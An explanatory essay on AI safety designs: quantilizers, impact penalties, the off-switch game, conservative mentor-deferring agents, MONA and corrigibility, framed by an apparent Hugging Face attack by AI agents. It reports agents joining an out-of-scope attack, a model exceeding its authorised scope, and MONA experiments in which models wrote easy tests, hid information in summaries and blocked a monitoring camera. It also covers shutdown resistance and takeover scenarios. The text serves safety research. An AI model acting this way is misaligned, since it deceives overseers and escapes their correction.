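To Cotra, the attack feels more than halfway from the reward hacks known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She expects that within another six months, frontier agents will probably be able to maintain a hidden presence inside an AI company, from which they might gradually gain control of its later models. She isn't sure that people will get another warning this clear. Her judgement deserves weight because she read the evidence at first hand, but "halfway" is only her impression. Her scenario ends with AI systems able to seize power, and she doesn't say what they would then do with people.

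The attack did little damage, but taking comfort from that would be a mistake. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Alexander compares it to deciding that cancer isn't so bad because its first symptom was a mild cough. The comparison is right about hacking, because people already know that worse attacks are possible. It works less well for extinction, because doctors know from experience what untreated cancer does, but nobody has any experience of an uncontrolled superintelligence.

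OpenAI wrote in August that it was already building many of its improvements to alignment training into its next generation of models. A month later, its model GPT-6.1 Astra still didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope. The new training had evidently not solved the problem, but this time OpenAI found the fault in its own tests, while it could still decide not to release the model.

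## Designs meant to be safe without foreseeing the plan

OpenAI caught the fault in GPT-6.1 Astra because its tests happened to expose it. Some researchers want designs that don't depend on such luck. These would limit the harm an AI can do, even by methods nobody has thought of, as a fuse protects a house against faults the electrician didn't foresee. One working design of this kind would show that unforeseeable methods don't make disaster inevitable.

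### Picking at random from trusted actions

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer in a paper for a 2016 workshop. A quantilizer needs a trusted distribution, γ, which gives each action a probability, such as the chance that a competent person would take it. It ranks the actions by their score on the stated goal, keeps the best-scoring fraction q, and picks one of those at random in proportion to γ. If q is 0.01, it picks from the top 1% of what that person would do, as scored on the stated goal.

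The designers don't need to know which actions are harmful. Let c(a) be the harm that action *a* does, which may be unknown but is never negative. The quantilizer discards all but a fraction q of γ and scales up what is left, so it can't make any action more than 1/q times as likely as γ does:

Q(a) ≤ γ(a) ÷ q

Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives:

Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1 ÷ q) × Σ γ(a) × c(a)

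The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. If an action drawn from γ has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a disaster and q is 0.01, the quantilizer's chance is at most one in ten million. A maximiser has no such limit, since it would choose the disastrous action every time if that action scored highest. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. The pick is very likely safe even if nobody knows which apple is rotten.

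But the risk adds up, and over a million actions the bound on the expected number of disasters reaches 0.1, compared with 0.001 for someone acting from γ. This bound also assumes that each action drawn from γ carries a one-in-a-billion risk whatever the AI has done before. Suppose instead that a disaster takes ten steps in a row, and a trusted person would take each one 10 percent of the time. That person would complete the sequence once in 10 billion attempts, while a quantilizer with q = 0.1 that ranked each step highest would complete it every time.

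MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. Designers can restore the bound on risk by having the AI choose whole ten-step plans, which would limit it to one in a billion per plan. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to longer sequences of decisions.

A quantilizer also has to stay fairly close to human ability. If people would think of a particular cure once in a trillion attempts, the AI needs a q of about a trillionth to find it reliably. With the same one-in-a-billion risk, the bound is then 1,000 expected disasters per action, which is too high to guarantee safety.

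*When to use quantilization* explains Taylor's proof that no method scores higher than quantilization on the stated goal without making some action more than 1/q times as likely as γ does. But her guarantee covers only hidden harms. If people occasionally do something enormously good that the goal doesn't mention, a quantilizer might not do it. When hidden benefits and hidden harms are both unlimited, only exact imitation of the trusted people gives any guarantee.

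*Embedded Agency* also points out that a quantilizer has no special reason to make its successors quantilizers. MIRI answers that handing decisions to a maximiser may be a bizarre action, and if trusted people would almost never do it, a quantilizer will rarely do it either. This answer, like the bound, depends on a good γ. If γ simply gave every action the same probability, it would offer little protection. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends his results on power-seeking to quantilizers with this uniform γ.

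### When the trusted person is an imitation

In practice, γ would probably come from a model trained to imitate people. Developers already use such models in a similar way when they penalise a language model for departing from its original version. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows how this approach can fail. In an unfamiliar situation, an imitator can't reliably predict what the person would do, so it gives some probability to actions the person would never take. An AI that is optimising hard can then seek out those actions.

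Suppose a trusted engineer would never cut power to a hospital, but the imitator was trained on no examples of that choice and assigns it a probability of one in 10,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 might then cut the power one time in 100. The bound would be zero if the quantilizer used the engineer's actual probabilities, but it has only the imitator's estimates.

Cohen and colleagues prove that once something simple and unprecedented has happened, an AI can score close to the maximum while departing very little from an ideal imitator. More examples of human behaviour help extremely slowly, because simple new events keep happening. Their example is self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions after training on enormous datasets.

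Nobody could run the ideal imitator in the theorem, so Cohen and colleagues tested the idea on the language model Mixtral. It played a teacher and earned rewards when a student's replies sounded positive. The researchers limited how far the teacher could depart from the original model to 10 or 20 natural units of information per conversation. The teacher learned to say nothing, because silence tended to produce an empty reply, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Another AI judged the original model's conversations better than those of the 20-unit teacher 89 percent of the time. A silent teacher is harmless, and the researchers say their systems were too weak to test the full theory.

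One proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, an AI that imitates a trusted person. It keeps every sufficiently plausible model of that person and assigns each action the lowest probability found in any of the models. If three models put the chance of an action at 5 percent, 1 percent and zero, the imitator uses zero. As long as one of the models is correct, the AI can't take an action that the person would never take. The imitator's probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the AI asks for help instead of acting. It asks less often over time, but nobody yet knows how to build a practical version.

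### Counting large changes against the AI

An impact penalty lets an AI act unlike any human, but counts large changes to the world against it, whatever they are:

total score = score on the stated goal − λ × impact

The designers choose the weight λ and must define impact without listing everything people value. Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein proposed one way to do this in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017). The AI would compare the world it expects with the world that would have existed if nobody had switched the AI on, and prefer plans that keep the two similar.

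Victoria Krakovna and colleagues suggested in 2018 measuring an AI's impact by what it makes impossible. Their measure, relative reachability, compares how easily the AI can reach each state of the world now with how easily it could have reached that state from a baseline. The impact is the average loss across all states. If half of all states contain an intact vase, smashing the vase makes those states unreachable and has an impact of about 0.5. Moving the vase has almost no impact, since the AI can move it back. Killing everyone is irreversible, so it should count as a large impact however the AI does it.

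Whether the penalty would deter the AI from a large impact depends on λ. The penalty at each time step is λ times relative reachability, which can't exceed 1, so the penalty can't exceed λ. If killing everyone gained the AI 1,000 points per step and λ were 100, it would go ahead. If λ is too large, the AI does nothing. Designers could start with a very large λ and lower it until the AI became useful, but this is safe only if useful behaviour appears before dangerous behaviour.

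Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli published in 2020, counts gains in ability as well as losses. It gives the AI some auxiliary goals and measures how much an action changes its ability to achieve them:

impact of a = average over auxiliary goals i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the AI could expect to collect for auxiliary goal *i* if it took action *a* in state *s*. An AI that seized an electricity grid could achieve most goals more easily, so it would incur a large penalty. The penalty therefore addresses instrumental convergence fairly directly.

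Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested the method in SafeLife, a set of large, randomly generated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow, move and die on a grid. The AI had to create or remove certain patterns and could easily wreck others on the way. With a single randomly generated auxiliary goal, it avoided many of these side effects and still completed its tasks, though it performed modestly worse. This is encouraging because a random goal contains no information about which patterns the experimenters wanted to keep. But SafeLife has no people for an AI to deceive, and the AI was far too simple to look for ways around the penalty.

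The penalty also measures the AI's abilities, not people's. If an AI could achieve its auxiliary goals equally well with or without humans, human deaths would add nothing to the penalty.

Every version needs a baseline, and Krakovna and colleagues built small test worlds that show how the choice can go wrong.

| What the AI compares the world with | What it may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The world when the AI started | Prevent changes that it didn't cause | It takes sushi off a conveyor belt so that nobody can eat it |
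| The world if the AI had never acted | Undo its own good work | It rescues a vase from a conveyor belt, collects the reward and puts the vase back to break |
| The world if the AI did nothing at this step | Ignore harm it has already set in motion | It leaves a door open, and the wind later knocks over a vase |

The first choice could be dangerous in a superintelligence, because people change the world all the time and the AI would have a reason to stop them. With the second, an AI that cured a disease might try to restore the old death rate. The third avoids both problems, but its weakness can be serious if an AI starts a slow process, such as warming the planet, and then treats each further rise in temperature as something that would have happened anyway. Designers can reduce this weakness by making the AI forecast the effects of each action before taking it, but this helps only with effects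 the AI can predict.

### An AI that doesn't know what people want

The penalties are designed for an AI that will pursue its stated goal unless something holds it back. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell instead considered an AI that has the same goal as its user but is unsure what that goal is. In their off-switch game, the AI can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the user decide whether to switch it off.

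Suppose the AI thinks an action has an 80 percent chance of being worth 10 to the user and a 20 percent chance of being worth −20. Acting immediately has an expected value of 4 (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20), and switching off is worth 0. If the user knows which case is real, they will allow the good action and stop the bad one, so letting them decide is worth 8. In general, where U is the action's value to the user:

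E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Letting a perfectly rational user decide is never worse for the AI than acting or switching itself off. The AI leaves the off switch alone because the user's decision gives it information it needs. This works even if only the AI could have thought of the action, provided the user can judge it.

Real users make mistakes. Suppose they make the wrong decision equally often in both cases. The table shows how the AI's confidence changes its willingness to defer.

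| AI's estimate that the action is bad | Value of acting immediately | Value of deferring to a perfect user | User error rate above which the AI acts anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 1% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 0.1% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

As the AI becomes more confident, it has less reason to leave the decision to a fallible person. Overruling that person does little harm if the AI's confidence is justified, but is dangerous if its model of human preferences is wrong. An AI that is 99.9 percent sure people want permanent grins will assume that someone reaching for the off switch is making a mistake. In 2018, Ryan Carey constructed cases in which errors in the AI's model removed its incentive to defer. Carlsmith adds in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that an AI might resolve its uncertainty in ways its users would hate, such as scanning their brains.

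Defenders of this approach reply that designers can have the AI consider a very broad range of preferences people might have. If that range includes people's actual preferences, evidence should eventually lead the AI towards them, and it should treat people's objections as part of the evidence. This is a good answer unless the range leaves out what people actually want. Designers would no longer have to write down the right goal, but they would still have to make sure the AI could learn it.

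The game also starts with an AI that already cares about what its user wants. The game shows why such an AI would accept shutdown, but not how to train one.

### Treating new situations as dangerous

A conservative AI doesn't need a correct model of human preferences if it recognises when it is outside its experience. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent whose actual rewards are between 0 and 1 per step, but which believes it could lose as much as L, a very large number. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from trying anything new and risks a large loss. Whenever its expected value falls to −1 or lower, it hands control to a trusted mentor, which could be a person or another AI.

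Let p be the probability the AI gives to a permanent loss of L per step. Since it can never earn more than 1, the value it expects is at most:

1 − (L + 1) × p

This is −1 or lower whenever p is at least 2 ÷ (L + 1). If L is a million, the AI has to hand over control once it puts the chance of permanent loss at about two in a million.

The AI can't rule out that a new kind of event will start the losses, and it gives this possibility more weight if a short computer program could recognise the event. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is large enough for events of a given complexity, the AI will never cause such an event before a mentor has. This is the most direct theoretical answer to premise 4, that nobody can list the harms in advance, because it covers every sufficiently simple event, including those nobody has thought of. For example, a short program could recognise when factory heat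 first exceeded 1 percent of absorbed sunlight. If the AI's observations included the heat, a large enough L would force it to let a mentor decide whether to exceed that level.

They also prove that the AI eventually performs at least about as well as its best mentor nearly all the time, while handing over control less and less often. In one version, the chance that it starts a practice session with a mentor at any given step falls from 10 percent after 1,000 steps to 1 percent after a million.

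The drawbacks are serious. Nobody can compute this agent's decisions exactly. Each additional bit needed to describe an event doubles the L required, so 100 more bits require an L about 10³⁰ times as large. The AI avoids good new events as well as terrible ones, and would never be the first to cause an easily described breakthrough that its mentors couldn't achieve. It might also build a successor without the same constraints, and a mentor who took control of the original might be unable to stop the successor. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest that more adventurous mentors could help with the lost breakthroughs if someone could verify that those mentors were safe, but they leave the successor problem open.

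Other researchers have tried to put a number on the danger of each action. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum had asked for a probability of safety with a proven margin of error, and *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) derives one. It considers many theories of how the world works. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds at every moment:

P(harm | true theory) ≤ largest value of [P(theory | data) × P(harm | theory)] ÷ (δ × P(true theory))

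P(true theory) is the probability the AI gave the true theory before seeing any data. Suppose that was 1 in 1,000 and δ is 1 percent. To certify that an action has less than a one-in-a-million chance of harm, the product in square brackets must be below one in 100 billion for every theory. Few interesting actions would pass. The bound also requires the true theory to be among those considered, and someone has to know P(true theory) roughly.

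A milder version of the same caution has worked in language models. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes adjusting a reward model to be pessimistic about a language model's answers. The language model did much better with the usual penalty for departing from its original version when the reward model was ordinary, but did better without that penalty when the reward model was pessimistic. This suggests pessimism can reduce over-optimisation in practice, though a chatbot has far fewer ways to cause harm than an agent that controls factories.

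### Short plans and approval of each step

Designers can also limit what an AI has to plan for by giving it a job with a definite end, a small budget and few tools. This limited-task AI stops when the job is done. Arbital combines this with a conservative definition of success. An AI that learns from examples to make burritos should make something close to those examples, instead of searching for the object that scores highest as a burrito. Limited tasks give an AI little reason to seek power, but many of the jobs people most want AI to do, such as running a company or developing a drug, take years.

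Google DeepMind researchers led by Sebastian Farquhar proposed a compromise in January 2025, called myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, or MONA. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with the rewards that come later, so it can teach an AI the first step of a scheme that pays off only at the end. MONA credits an action only with its immediate reward and an overseer's judgement of whether it looks like a good step:

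Ordinary training: r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

MONA: r₁ + the overseer's approval of the first step

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at each step, and γ is the discount on later ones. The overseer can think years ahead, but the AI doesn't learn from how the plan turns out.

In one MONA experiment, a language model wrote tests for a computer program, then wrote the program, and earned a reward if the program passed. Ordinary training taught it to write easy tests. Suppose the later reward is 10 for easy tests and 6 for good tests, while the overseer rates easy tests at 0.2 and good ones at 0.9. If ordinary training added the overseer's rating to the later reward, easy tests would still score higher, at 10.2 to 6.9. MONA doesn't count the later reward when scoring the test-writing step, so good tests would score higher, at 0.9 to 0.2.

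In another experiment, which involved loan applications, a model given ordinary training learned to hide hints about applicants in summaries that were supposed to leave that information out. In a third, a simulated agent was supposed to push only one box into a hole while a camera monitored it. With ordinary training, it learned to block the camera with a box and then push in more. MONA prevented the unwanted scheme in all three experiments without requiring the overseer to foresee it.

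MONA doesn't prevent tricks that work in a single step, such as persuading the overseer that a bad action is good, which a superintelligence might be very good at. The overseer could approve only steps it understood, but it would then reject strange and brilliant ones, as many Go experts would have rejected AlphaGo's Move 37. MONA works by not teaching long schemes, so an AI that had already learned a long-term goal in some other way could still pursue it through steps that each looked harmless. The experiments were small and didn't test that case.

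### An AI that refuses to go rogue

A corrigible AI accepts correction or shutdown by its operators even when its own goals would favour resisting. In his November 2025 essay, Carlsmith argues that building such an AI leaves more room for error than giving an AI control of the future. He accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that a slightly wrong long-term goal leads to an almost worthless world if an AI pursues it hard enough. But he doesn't think anyone should be trying to build an AI that could safely be put in charge of everything. Even an AI with perfect long-term goals might take over, since it would use the power well.

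He wants AI systems that follow instructions and reject options such as resisting shutdown. Their most important motives would concern actions rather than outcomes. For example, an AI motivated to minimize the number of lies might lie today to prevent five tomorrow, while an AI with a motive against lying checks whether what it is about to say is a lie and, if so, doesn't say it.

Carlsmith thinks a motive like this can be somewhat wrong and still work. He imagines an AI that has learned "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout its training but differs in a few odd cases. The AI may still behave honestly in every case that matters, just as two honest people can disagree about strange hypotheticals and both be trustworthy. He compares it to an image classifier, which can recognise cats in photographs well even if its concept of a cat isn't quite human. Producing the most cat-like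 image possible is a harder test of that concept, because searching for an extreme tends to lead to images where the concept is wrong.

This distinction is sound, but it is less reassuring if the AI also pursues a long-term outcome. Suppose the AI fails to recognise one harmful plan in 1,000 as forbidden, at random. If it comes across five harmful plans, the chance that it fails to recognise at least one is about 0.5 percent. If it searches a million harmful plans for a way to make money, about 1,000 will wrongly seem permitted, and it can choose the most profitable of them.

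Carlsmith concedes that people will want AI systems that pursue results over years. He says that perhaps the main worry about constraining such systems is the nearest unblocked strategy, a harmful option similar to the prohibited ones that the prohibition misses. He proposes restricting the systems' options as well as their motives. Security and monitoring don't have to block every harmful plan if they leave only a few available. He expects this to work best for systems of intermediate ability, which could then help people make the next generation safe.

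He makes other concessions:

- A motive with too little weight gives way when enough is at stake, while one with unlimited weight could leave the AI obsessed with the tiniest risk of breaking its rule.
- Strange motives make it harder to predict what an AI will do in a new situation.
- His argument offers no additional protection against an AI that only pretends to follow instructions.
- Relying on a superintelligence with strange motives to refuse power would still be extremely dangerous.

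He wrote the essay shortly before joining Anthropic, and said he was speaking only for himself.

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that corrigibility is the better near-term target, according to Carlsmith, but think attempts to achieve it will fail with anything like present methods. They say a superintelligence would constantly meet situations radically unlike its training, because it would be more intelligent and have more options. A motive that had looked like obedience might then turn out to be something else. Yudkowsky also thinks corrigibility is unnatural for an agent that pursues goals, since almost any goal gives it a reason to avoid being switched off.

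Carlsmith replies that the change needn't be so abrupt. Developers could make an AI more capable while it had no opportunity to go rogue, then train and test it again at its new level before giving it more freedom. He also asks for an argument that corrigibility is fragile, comparable to the argument that human values are fragile. It would have to show that a small error in an AI's motive to refuse would lead the AI to seize power, not just to behave oddly or imperfectly in some situations.

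That request is reasonable, but the attack on Hugging Face weakens the case for optimism. Many of the agents recognised that the attack was out of scope and joined in anyway, so they had the right concept but gave it too little weight. OpenAI's repeat of the test suggests that this weight may depend a good deal on the setting and can probably be increased.

### What the limits cost

All of these designs give up some performance. A quantilizer passes over the best plan, an impact penalty discourages large improvements as well as large harms, and MONA gives no credit for a step the overseer can't appreciate. Cohen and colleagues say their method leads to "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance", not the best possible performance. Carlsmith notes that an AI that can't break the law will find it harder to make money than one that can.

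A developer that removed the limits might therefore sell a better product. It would get most of the resulting profit, while everyone would share the risk. If ten companies could build a superintelligence, and each had an independent 95 percent chance of keeping its limits, the chance that all ten would keep them is about 60 percent.

Commercial pressure also favours some limits. The silent teacher shows that too much optimisation can spoil a product, and customers have good reason to prefer an AI that does what they ask. Carlsmith sees strong commercial reasons to build systems that pursue results over several years, but no clear ones to build systems that try to control the distant future. Companies will probably keep the limits that make their products more reliable, but they may drop those that prevent rare disasters and have noticeable drawbacks in everyday use. Keeping these may require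 laws or agreements between companies.

A careless company that built an unrestricted AI system wouldn't necessarily cause human extinction. Carlsmith hopes that if some AI systems go rogue, people can use the many that still follow instructions to deal with them. Whether that would work depends on how much the safety limits weakened the safe systems. If they were only slightly weaker, their numbers could make up for it, but they might not be able to stop an unrestricted system that could do things they couldn't recognise.
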